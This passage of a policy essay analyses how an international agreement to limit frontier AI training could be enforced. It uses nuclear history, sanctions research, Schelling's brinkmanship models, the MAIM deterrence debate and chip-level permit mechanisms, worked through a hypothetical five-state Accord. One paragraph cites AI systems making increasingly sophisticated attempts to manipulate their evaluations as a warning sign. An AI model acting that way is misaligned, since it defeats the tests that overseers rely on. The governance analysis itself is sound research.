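In 1946 the United States proposed an international body with much stronger powers than any that exists today. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all nuclear activities that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and license and inspect the rest. The treaty would set severe penalties in advance for countries that built bombs illegally or seized the Authority's plants, and would make punishment as immediate and certain as possible. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto in such cases, so that it could not be used to protect violators.

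The United States would destroy its own bombs only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

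The Authority would have met most of the conditions if the Soviet Union had been the violator. It would have controlled the uranium, no veto could have protected a violator, and most UN members at the time were friendly to the United States, so they would probably have been willing to punish the Soviet Union. The Soviet government could see this, and it had little reason to give such power to a majority it distrusted while only the United States had atomic bombs.

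Punishing the United States or the Soviet Union might well have meant war, and member states would have had to fight it because the Authority would have had no army capable of doing so. The Authority would have been less credible against the United States, since few governments would have joined a war against their main protector. Dean Acheson, who oversaw the earlier American report on which Baruch based his plan, later wrote that the language about punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance.

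Stalin had reasons besides the penalties to reject the plan. He had already ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and inspections would have opened a very secretive country to foreigners. Some historians doubt that he would have accepted any version of the plan. But Arland could have the same objection as the Soviet Union. If its four rivals appointed the whole board, Arland might expect to be the only member punished, and refuse to join.

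### The referral of Iran

The IAEA has much less power than Baruch's Authority. Its inspectors can find that a state has broken its promises, but only the agency's Board of Governors, which consists of 35 governments, can report the state to the Security Council. The IAEA can withhold its own technical assistance, but any serious punishment is up to the Council. In Iran's case the process took more than four years:

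| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2002 | An Iranian exile group reveals a secret enrichment site at Natanz |
| November 2003 | The IAEA reports years of concealed nuclear work, but its Board does not refer Iran to the Council |
| September 24, 2005 | The Board finds Iran in noncompliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions |
| February 4, 2006 | The Board votes 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council |
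| July 31, 2006 | The Council demands that Iran suspend enrichment by the end of August |
| December 23, 2006 | The Council imposes its first sanctions |

After the Board found Iran in noncompliance, the first sanctions took another 15 months, nearly twice the eight months the Accord's members would have.

Much of the delay was deliberate. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which suspended enrichment for part of this time. They also wanted the support of Russia and China, which might have vetoed sanctions after a quicker referral. Both abstained in September 2005 but voted for the referral in February 2006, and the Council adopted sanctions unanimously that December.

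The governments on the Board also had other dealings with each other, which could affect their votes. In January 2006 the American ambassador in New Delhi warned that Congress would probably reject a nuclear deal with India if India did not vote against Iran. India voted for the referral. The pressure favored punishment in this case, but Arland could press its trading partners in the same way to vote against punishment.

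Iran responded to the referral by ending its voluntary cooperation with more intrusive inspections, and by April it had announced enriching uranium to the level used in power plants. The Board could not withhold anything Iran needed for enrichment. An inspectorate that can only report a breach gives other governments better evidence, but those governments must still decide whether to punish it.

### Whether institutions hold sanctions together

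An international body that cannot punish anyone itself may still help governments keep a promise to punish. Lisa Martin tested this in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), using 99 episodes of economic sanctions from a catalogue by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. She found that other governments cooperated more with the country leading the sanctions when an international institution had called for them, and also when the leading country bore a substantial cost itself, which made its commitment look serious.

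Martin argued that institutions let governments link sanctions to other issues. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the European Community banned Argentine imports for a month to support Britain. Support weakened after a British submarine sank an Argentine cruiser, and Italy and Ireland dropped out in May. The other members kept the ban, which Martin attributed partly to bargaining over farm prices and Britain's contribution to the Community's budget.

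But earlier statistical studies had found that sanctions with more international cooperation were less likely to succeed. Daniel Drezner tested two explanations for this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), again with data from the Hufbauer catalogue. Large coalitions might struggle to agree on what to demand, or their members might agree and then quietly resume trade. His results favored the second explanation. Coalitions backed by an international organization did better than ad hoc ones, whose members tended to backslide.

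Neither study shows what would happen if a coalition created a new enforcement body. Organizations mostly support sanctions that many governments already want, and those sanctions might have held together without that support. Still, the results are encouraging for the Accord, because the board would have to prevent backsliding for only a little over four months. By then, Arland would have lost more than it gained by defecting.

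### A council with two vetoes

The UN Charter gave the great powers a veto, partly because they would not have joined without one. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes a similar concession. Article III creates an Executive Council that can expand but starts with only the United States and China as members. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work, such as tracking chips and checking training runs.

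The council would control the technical body closely. It would appoint the Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall that person at any time. Council members would also fund the regular budget, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. In Alter's terms, the Director-General would be an agent rather than a trustee.

The treaty sets very short deadlines for disputes. Under Article XI, a government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, allows up to ten days for an explanation. If the answer is not good enough, the complaint goes to the council, which makes all its active decisions by consensus. This lets a council member protect itself at almost every step:

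| Step | Rule in the draft treaty | If the accused sits on the council |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise inspection | The council must agree; inspectors then get access within 24 hours | It can block the inspection |
| Finding of a violation | The council decides, presumably by consensus | It can block the finding |
| Sanctions | The council can "call for" them | It can block the call |
| Sabotage or military action | Any member "may" act on credible evidence; the council reviews the action afterwards | It cannot block the action |

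No penalty is automatic, even against a state outside the council. The council can require the state to give up AI chips, but if the state refuses, the council can only call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. Each government then decides whether to do what the council asks, as under the League of Nations' 1921 resolutions.

The vetoes do favor restraint when a state asks for permission to train a model. A medium-sized training run needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country's inspectors can block it. In an emergency, the Director-General can also tighten the computing limits immediately for up to 30 days, after which the change needs the council's approval.

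If China or the United States were the defector, the other would have to rely mainly on the right in Article XII to take cyber and military action and to seize chips. The drafters call the deterrence this provides "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". A government that uses the right must state its target and the conditions for stopping. The other parties promise not to retaliate if the action was necessary and proportionate, but the defector would be unlikely to accept that a strike on its own data centers was proportionate.

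The technical body would still help by improving the evidence. It must share everything it learns with the US and Chinese governments, which would also keep gathering their own intelligence. Either government could therefore act sooner and with more confidence, but its threat would be only as credible as its willingness to risk war with a nuclear power.

The members could exclude the accused from the vote, but in a council of two this would leave the accused's main rival as the only judge. A larger council would be fairer. For example, if the Accord's four loyal members judged Arland by majority vote, Belmark could not convict it alone. But the great powers would then be unable to block a majority that voted against them, the prospect that led the Soviet Union to reject Baruch's plan.

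### Penalties that banks carry out

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering, punishes states less directly, through two public lists. According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, the "grey list" names countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses in their rules, and the "black list" names high-risk countries against which FATF calls for action. In June 2026, FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list, removed Algeria and Namibia from it, and kept Iran on the black list (U.S. Treasury, 2026).

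When FATF lists a country, banks check transactions with it more carefully, or avoid them, partly because their own regulators may penalize them if they miss a crime. Each bank therefore has its own reason to act without FATF imposing fines or a government ordering an embargo. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

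In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026), a former chair of FATF's risk group, proposes a similar system for AI. She thinks finance is a better model than nuclear arms control because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide. Independent panels of public and private experts would assess both companies and states. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, while the rest would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, but wants a broader coalition such as the G20 to back it.

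In September, Wagman (2026) also suggested, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that the United States and China agree in advance on warning signs of danger. If these signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause. Her examples include a sharp rise in the computing power a developer uses, AI systems doing much more AI research on their own, and increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations.

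An inspector with access to a data center could measure computing power fairly easily. It would be much harder to judge whether attempts at manipulation have become more sophisticated, and the United States and China would both want a say in who decides. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but she wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences severe enough, that each side prefers to comply.

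The FATF model would probably work best on countries that need foreign banks or chips and have little power over the states that control them. It has been less effective against powerful countries. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, but over the next two years its members did not agree to blacklist Russia, although Ukraine repeatedly asked them to. FATF's full membership meets only three times a year. If the Accord's board followed that calendar, Arland might gain four months by starting its breach after a meeting.

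The Accord could still borrow the idea of giving companies their own reasons to punish. If Corvia's regulators fined any chipmaker that supplied a listed state, chipmakers would stop selling to Arland once it was listed, without a new order from the minister. But the minister could tell the regulators not to impose the fines, so the law would have to require them to act on the listing.

### Pooling the computing power

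Some proposals would give an international organization physical control of most of the computing power used for frontier AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced systems. In a more recent version of the idea, the organization would also run these systems for its members. It would punish minor violations by withholding its best models, and more serious violations by withholding all advanced models or the computing power itself. Harsher penalties would need more votes.

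Such an organization would control something that every member needs, so it could punish a member easily by no longer providing it. Corvia would not have to cancel a sale or lead an embargo. Pooling chips would also reduce the reward for defection, since Arland would have far fewer of them for a secret project. If this lowered Arland's chance of winning the race below about 0.56, Arland would comply without any sanctions.

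Much would depend on where the data centers were. If most of them were in Arland, its government could send in soldiers and take the chips. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the American report behind the Baruch Plan, addressed the same problem by proposing to spread nuclear plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would then gain only a limited advantage and would alert everyone else. The Accord could likewise divide the chips among the five members and keep Arland's share too small for a full training run.

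The members would also need protection from the organization itself, which might gain a decisive advantage. Its staff could misuse its systems, or one government could take control of it. Some versions of the plan therefore let a minority of members, perhaps 30%, shut down its data centers. In the Accord, two of the five governments would be enough. This would be a strong check, but it would also let Arland, with one ally such as a frightened Dunmere, stop the organization's work while Arland continued its own secret project.

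Arland would also have to give up the most to join. It would have to hand over its chips before it knew whether the others would keep to the agreement. It would be more likely to agree if all five transferred their chips in stages, with each stage starting only after inspectors had confirmed that the previous one was complete.

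## Threats that leave something to chance

Automatic rules and strict enforcement boards both aim to make a penalty certain. This cannot work for the most severe penalties, such as war. Arland would never believe that the other members would choose to fight over one data center, because a war would hurt them far more than the breach. But a government that would never choose a disaster might still choose a small risk of one, so Arland could believe a threat to take that risk.

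### Rocking the boat

Schelling gave the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one of them says he will tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row. To do this, he only needs to prefer a small chance of drowning to doing the rowing himself.

Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Neither the person who makes it nor the target fully controls whether the disaster happens. He compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper on the way down, rather than a cliff edge where a climber can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. Brinkmanship means walking down the slope on purpose, even though the climber may slip despite his best efforts and drag down whoever shares his rope.

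The risk has to be real. A government can't create it by announcing that it was 2% ready for war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping the peace, such as sending more troops, introducing new weapons or taking on a headstrong ally. This differs from an automatic sanction, a randomized penalty and an ambiguous warning:

| Kind of threat | What follows a breach | What the target may doubt |
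|---|---|---|
| Automatic sanction | A fixed penalty, for certain | Whether the mechanism works and stays switched on |
| Randomized penalty | A lottery, at odds the punisher chose | Whether the punisher would obey the lottery |
| Ambiguous warning | The punisher decides at the time | Whether the punisher would want to act |
| Threat that leaves something to chance | A risk of disaster that neither side fully controls | How large the risk is |

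If Corvia says only that it "may" stop selling chips, it admits it has not bound itself, and Arland will guess that Corvia would rather keep its customer. Schelling thought it could make sense to leave an enemy uncertain about how events would turn out, but not about one's motives.

Schelling saw a large role for chance in how governments make decisions. A decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room and which studies they have finished. Officials act on incomplete evidence, and two governments can each commit to a position that neither will give up. The threat also stays credible when nothing happens, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette gives a player no reason to think the game is safe.

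### How much risk is enough

Suppose the inspectors have found Arland's data center and the four loyal members can create some risk of war, r, that lasts until Arland shuts it down. Measured from what it gets inside the Accord, Arland gains 0.26 if it defies them and avoids war, and loses 5 in a war. It gives in when

0.26(1 − r) < 5r,

which means when r is above 0.26 / 5.26, or about 4.9%.

The members, measured from what they get if they let the breach stand, together gain 1 if Arland gives in and lose 10 in a war. If they have to run the whole risk to make Arland give in, they will do so only when

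1 − r > 10r,

which means when r is below 1 / 11, or about 9.1%. A risk between 4.9% and 9.1% is large enough to move Arland and small enough for the members to run. Below that range Arland ignores the threat, and above it Arland doesn't believe it.

The losses here are much larger than in Aarne and Petrie's model, where any catastrophe costs a state just 1. The members' gain is larger too. The payoffs used earlier would put it at 0.46, so a gain of 1 assumes that they dread living under Arland's domination. The result depends heavily on such choices:

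| Situation | Risk needed to stop Arland | Most the members would run |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| The members gain only 0.46 if Arland gives in | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| A war would cost Arland only 2 | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Arland gains 0.8 by defying them | 13.8% | 9.1% |
| Arland gains 0.8, and the members gain 2 if it gives in | 13.8% | 16.7% |

A workable risk exists only if the ratio of Arland's gain to its loss in a war is smaller than the same ratio for the members.

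Arland gains 0.8 if it is certain to win the race (2 × 0.9 × 1 − 1). If the members' payoffs stay the same, no credible risk can stop Arland once its gain exceeds 0.5, which happens when its chance of winning passes about 83%. A growing lead would also reduce what Arland stood to lose in a war, and a decisive advantage would leave it with little to lose. So this kind of threat, like a trade sanction, works best early. The members might become more desperate as Arland pulled ahead, and a workable range could then reopen, but with a risk of war around 15% instead of 7%.

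Some members would have more to lose than others. Suppose each gets a quarter of the gain, but Corvia lies next to Arland and would lose 5 in a war, half of the total loss. Corvia would then accept at most a 4.8% risk of war (0.25 / 5.25), and would want to stop just short of the risk needed to persuade Arland.

The threat also depends on how long the members will keep up the pressure. Schelling compared a 1% risk of disaster each week to steady weekly damage. At that rate, the total risk to everyone would be about 30% if a defector held out for eight months, but only about 2% if it complied within two weeks. The members could therefore threaten Arland with a large total risk while expecting to run a small one. But if Arland thought they would give up within five weeks, it would expect a total risk of at most about 4.9% and would hold out.

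A small risk is also safer when the threat fails. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Arland will not stop no matter what the members do, perhaps because its government has lost control of the company running the project. If the members threaten certain war and have to carry it out when Arland defies them, the threat is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 to them, so they would do better not to make it. If they instead threaten a 5% risk of war in response to defiance, the threat is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.85. This is one of Schelling's arguments for randomized threats, and it applies equally to a risk that comes from events.

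### When neither side knows the other's limit

In a real crisis, neither side would know the other's payoffs. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, modeled brinkmanship as a bargaining game between two states that are each unsure of the other's resolve. In outline, the game goes like this:

1. One state accepts the status quo or escalates.
2. Escalation creates a chance that the crisis gets out of control and ends in disaster.
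3. If it doesn't, the other state gives in or escalates further, which increases the danger.
4. They keep taking turns until one gives in or disaster strikes.

A state's resolve is the greatest risk it would run rather than give in, so Arland's is 4.9% and the members' is 9.1%. If everyone knew this, Arland would stop at once. When each side's resolve is private information, the more resolute side can lose. Suppose the members wrongly believe there is an even chance that Arland's leaders would never give in. Running a 5% risk would then give them an expected gain of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and an expected loss of 0.5. They would back down, although they would accept almost twice as much risk as Arland if they were sure it would work.

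Powell therefore concluded that describing brinkmanship as a contest of resolve is misleading. He found that greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail, and that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. For example, if Arland overestimates the members' resolve, better intelligence will make Arland more willing to defy them.

*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) presents a two-sided model of the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time. Because the crisis lasts for days, each government can hold out a little longer in the hope that the other will back down first, whereas each driver in the usual version of chicken chooses only once.

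The balance of military strength matters little in these models. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds it by letting the challenger decide how much force to use. More force improves the challenger's chance of winning a limited war but also raises the risk of a nuclear one. The main result is that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. In the model, if force raises the nuclear risk more steeply, severe fighting also becomes less likely but minor fighting more likely. The Accord's members would face a similar choice between a mild measure, such as stopping chip sales, and an attack on the data center. If they suspected that Arland was more determined than they were, they would lean toward the mild measure.

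*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* also accounts for how long a war lasts. Schram (2025) assumes that a war can turn nuclear at any moment, so a longer war carries more risk, and that evenly matched armies fight for longer. If p is the defender's chance of winning, the war ends by conventional means at a rate of α / (p(1 − p)) and turns nuclear at a rate of n. With α = 1 and n = 0.2, an even war has about a 4.8% chance of turning nuclear, compared with about 1.8% for a war that the defender has a 90% chance of winning.

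Schram finds that nuclear risk strengthens deterrence by making war worse for the challenger, but also weakens it by making the defender less willing to respond. The defender may therefore need a larger army to make its threat believable. The risk can also encourage states to act quickly and with great force, which is how he explains the Soviet suppression of the 1956 Hungarian uprising. His result complicates the case for raising penalties slowly, because the longer a dangerous dispute lasts, the more chances there are for something to go wrong.

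Other researchers doubt that risk is what makes military threats work. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent with a limited conventional operation if, among other conditions, the operation can succeed without escalating to the level the challenger wants to avoid. On this view, coalition members would gain more from a reliable way to disable one data center than from a general fear of war.

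### Who loses control

If leaders can always stop before the last step, the source of the chance is unclear. Even after an accident, somebody normally has to order a nuclear launch, and a rational leader who expects retaliation would refuse. Powell raised this problem in 1985, arguing that Schelling's threat depends on somebody acting irrationally and that the threat leaves nothing to chance if nobody would.

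Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, accept that leaders keep the choice but doubt that they always make it rationally. In their account, chance events matter because people have to react to them while frightened, angry or humiliated. They identify three sources of risk: accidents, leaders' limited self-control, and leaders' limited control over others. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Neither event forced Kennedy or Khrushchev to start a war, but each had to wonder how the other would respond.

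Pauly and McDermott base this account on research into how people make decisions under stress, and they offer it as a theory rather than a formal model of how the two sides interact. They warn that it may not apply outside nuclear crises. Still, it fits a coalition well in one respect, because four governments that cannot control each other create more uncertainty than one acting alone. For example, Belmark might attack Arland's data center without asking the other members, and Arland would know that Corvia and Dunmere could not be sure of preventing it.

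The same uncertainty makes the risk very hard to set. No official could tell the members whether a naval blockade carried a 3% or a 12% chance of war, yet in the example 3% is too little to stop Arland and 12% is more than the members would accept. The members might think they were within the workable range when they were well outside it. Arland's estimate of the risk could also differ from theirs, and its own estimate determines whether it is deterred.

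A state might try to escape the shared danger. Pauly and McDermott discuss Matthew Kroenig's argument that a country with a superior nuclear arsenal can run greater risks because it would suffer less in a war. In the example of the two climbers, such a state tries to cut the rope before pushing the other off. Pauly and McDermott reply that its advantage may be too small to protect it, and that its rival may act first on seeing the attempt. A decisive advantage would protect it, and Arland's secret training run is an attempt to gain one. The most dangerous moment may therefore come when the others discover the project but can still stop it.

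### Whether sanctions can carry this kind of risk

Sanctions leave something to chance only if they might set off a much larger disaster that the governments involved could not reliably stop. Closing a market is an ordinary penalty, because governments decide to do it, can usually reverse it, and can predict its direct cost fairly well.

One route is retaliation. Arland might respond to closed markets with cyberattacks, which can spread much further than the attacker intended. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion in damage, by an American government estimate. If Arland's attack accidentally shut down hospitals in Dunmere, the government there might feel compelled to respond far more harshly than it had planned.

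Financial contagion is another such threat. If Estholm froze Arland's funds, Arland's AI companies might default on loans from banks in all five countries. Suppose a financial crisis would cost Arland 1 and the other four a combined 2. Arland would give in only if it saw more than a 21% chance of a crisis (0.26 / 1.26), and the members would accept a chance of up to 33%. The threat could therefore work between those two figures, but even 21% is a very high risk. Arland would also expect central banks to lend to banks in trouble, because the members could hardly convince it that they would let their own banks fail.

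Economic damage may deter more when added to a military threat. Kristofer Seibt, a US Army strategist, argues that a war over Taiwan would cut trade routes and supply chains and could cause an economic and political crisis in China that its leaders would struggle to control. He thinks the prospect of such a crisis would add to deterrence, though perhaps not as much as the fear of military escalation. Even so, he calls relying on uncontrolled escalation deeply unsatisfying and ultimately unsustainable.

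Sanctions can also lead to war. In July 1941, after Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Many historians think he meant to let Japan keep buying some oil. But officials, including Dean Acheson, would not release the money to pay for it, and the freeze became a full oil embargo. Japan depended on the United States for most of its oil, and in December it attacked Pearl Harbor. The embargo carried a risk that Roosevelt did not fully control, but the Japanese government chose to fight rather than give in.

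If the Accord's sanctions carried a 2% chance of war, Arland's expected loss from them would rise from 0.50 to about 0.60, so it would comply if it thought them at least 44% likely, rather than 52%. But the same risk would give the members a joint expected loss of about 0.20. Corvia's chip cutoff brings the four a gain of 0.27 and a loss of 0.10, so the added risk would turn their net gain of 0.17 into a small loss. An enforcement board that only added up their interests would then refuse to order the cutoff. The risk of war makes a sanction more frightening but also less likely to be imposed, which is another form of Schram's problem.

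### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of AI deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They argue that rivals would attempt such sabotage by default, and want governments to turn this tendency into a more stable arrangement.

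The proposal includes an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step does damage and adds to the risk of war. The table below applies the earlier thresholds to a dispute between Arland and the other members, with invented risks for each step. Only the new risk at each step counts, because neither side can undo the danger it has already survived.

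| Step | Added risk of war (invented) | Enough if Arland gains 0.26? | Enough if Arland gains 0.8? | Would the members run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 1% | No | No | Yes |
| Open cyberattack | 3% | No | No | Yes |
| Physical attack on a data center | 8% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wider hostilities | 25% | Yes | Yes | No |

If Arland expects to gain 0.26, it should stop before the third step. If it is certain to win the race, only wider hostilities would frighten it enough to stop, and it would not expect the members to start them.

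Sabotage can also work by slowing the project down, even if it frightens no one. If it cut Arland's chance of winning from 0.7 to below about 0.56, the project would no longer be worthwhile for Arland. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment. Belmark would gain from slowing its closest rival anyway, so saying it would do so is closer to what Schelling called a warning than to a threat.

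### The critics and the reply

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers could restart from an earlier version of a damaged model, and an attack might reach only part of the hardware. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. If delay is not enough to deter a state that hopes for world dominance, the saboteur has to threaten wider attacks, which are much more likely to start a war.

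The essay also questions whether governments could see the red line, the point at which sabotage would begin. Hendrycks's main example of such a line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Companies could approach this in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack, and they cannot always predict what their own models will be able to do. A rival government would know even less. It could threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections it might not know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would prefer a much earlier line, based on advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. Like the Accord's limit on training, this would follow Schelling's advice to attach threats to visible acts.

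In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answered several other critics who had raised similar objections. They wrote that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to respond. They also argued that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. In their view, governments can clarify their limits through talks, and early steps on the escalation ladder can show that a rival has gone too far.

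Their example shows that a vague threshold can be compatible with deterrence, although rivals might have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. It is weaker evidence on whether a government would act at all. Few people doubt that the United States would respond to an attack that shut down the country. Arland has much better reason to doubt that Corvia would go to war over a data center, and a vague threshold would not remove that doubt.

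Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND raised a different problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses about as much by stopping its own project as it does if rivals sabotage it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, and that its refusal to negotiate would show rivals that it was hostile. The risk of war is another reason not to try. Even if sabotage were certain to return Arland to its position inside the Accord with no other loss, a 5% chance of war along the way would make trying worse than complying. But relying on this risk adds to the danger in MAIM that its supporters want to reduce.

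Hendrycks and Khoja say that many critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They also distinguish it from nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on disrupting a project before it becomes a threat. It can therefore deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. But secrecy would make it harder to communicate through small steps, because Arland might mistake covert sabotage for a technical failure or blame the wrong country.

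Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written after that reply, estimates how likely MAIM is to work if the United States is ahead and China tries to stop it. The argument has three parts, each conditional on the ones before:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months | about 60% |
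| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25%. The figures are personal judgments, and the second depends on the third, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. Delaney thinks China might hesitate because missile strikes on a rival's civilian data centers would be far outside current practice, and because it might hope to catch up by copying American advances. On the other side, the American public has shown little desire for world dominance, and China might offer to limit its own AI development in return.

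Delaney treats whether governments should want MAIM as a separate question. The answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and how one values a future shared with China. Someone who favors MAIM might build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and leave them somewhat open to cyberattack so that a rival would not need missiles. Someone who prefers that America race would strengthen the data centers' defenses and promise severe retaliation. Delaney recommends research on verification in either case.

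Building data centers in remote places would make the members more willing to attack Arland's, because they would have less reason to fear a war. But Arland would also have less reason to fear one. If the added risk of war fell from 8% to 4%, it would be below the 4.9% needed to make Arland give in, so the attack could succeed only by putting the data center out of action.

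## Enforcement built into chips and AI agents

If the members could make the chips in Arland's data center stop working, they would not need to attack it. Some researchers have proposed AI chips that run only with a valid permit, a signed digital message that expires after a set time. If nobody renews the permit, the chip shuts down, wherever it is.

### Preventing a breach and punishing one

The members could use permits to prevent a breach or to punish one. They could issue permits that cover only training runs below the Accord's limit, so that Arland's chips would block anything larger. After a breach, they could stop renewing the permits for all of Arland's chips, including those that run the AI services it sells abroad.

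Prevention can make sanctions unnecessary by lowering Arland's chance of winning the race (w) below about 0.56. Punishment deters Arland only if Arland expects it.

Withholding permits also stops chips that Arland already owns, which an embargo cannot do. Suppose Arland stockpiles enough chips for the whole training run, and each chip needs a new permit every three months. Even if Arland renews every permit the day before inspectors find the data center in month four, the chips stop in month seven, five months before Arland expects a decisive advantage. With yearly permits, the chips could run until month sixteen, too late to prevent that advantage.

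### How the chips would work

The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes placing a "guarantee processor" between an AI chip and the outside world, where it can check everything that passes between them. A sealed enclosure surrounds the chip and processor. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret key that the chip uses to sign its reports. The circuit can also destroy the chip by blowing many tiny fuses. Nobody can trigger it remotely.

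The guarantee processor can sign statements about what the chip has done. Software can combine the statements from thousands of chips into one, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computing power to train, without revealing the exact amount or the method. The processor can also enforce rules, such as a limit on training runs. Depending on the agreement, the chip's owner or a group of governments could set these rules.

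Rival states would all have to trust the device. Corvia makes the Accord's chips, so Arland might fear that Corvia had hidden a way to switch them off. Aarne and Petrie recommend an open design that every government can examine. Two blocs that still distrust each other could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also take random samples from the production line. If they tested one device in 1,000 and 1,000 devices were compromised, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

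### Evidence or enforced rules

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. Under a verification agreement, the chips only supply evidence that their owners are keeping to the limits. If a state breaks the limits or stops supplying evidence, the others decide how to retaliate, and would probably drop the limits themselves. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, and no state can unilaterally change the rules on its own chips.

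Verification would give the Accord a clearer trigger, but Corvia's government would still have to decide whether to stop its chip sales. A ruleset removes that decision. A state that makes its own chips could leave the agreement by producing chips without the mechanism, but this would take long enough for the others to react.

Good rules are hard to write because the chip has only technical information for identifying dangerous computations, and misuse often depends on what people later do with the results. A ceiling on computing power is much easier to program than a ban on dangerous research. Aarne and Petrie therefore think it might work best for chips to block the most dangerous kinds of training and for states to share test results for other powerful models.

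Either kind of agreement could also include permits for individual chips. These would help when a government says that some of its chips have gone missing, which might be true or a cover for a secret project. The government could show good faith by agreeing to let the missing chips' permits expire. In the Accord, this would shut down Arland's unregistered data center if Arland had reported the center's chips as lost.

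### Who signs the updates

A ruleset needs a procedure for changing the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest delivering them in updates to the chip's built-in software:

1. A few approvers, probably major states or blocs, each hold a signing key. New rules need the signatures of all of them.
2. Each update expires after, for example, three months. A chip without a current update locks.
3. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, some of them, such as a majority, can extend the current ones.
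4. Instead of locking completely, an expired chip could fall back on a stricter "baseline" ruleset.

When chips need renewed permits to keep running, members can impose a sanction by doing nothing. Snapback also let sanctions begin without a vote in favor, but officials and banks then had to carry them out, whereas a chip with an expired permit stops without any official acting. Suppose Arland's chips have their own permits, and renewing them takes signatures from three of the other four members. If the four are split as in the snapback example, Corvia signs, Belmark refuses, and Dunmere and Estholm let the date pass, so the chips stop because the renewal has only one of the three required signatures.

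This works only if each member's chips have separate permits. If all five states depend on the same update, letting it expire would also shut down the loyal members' chips, so Arland would doubt that those members would let it happen.

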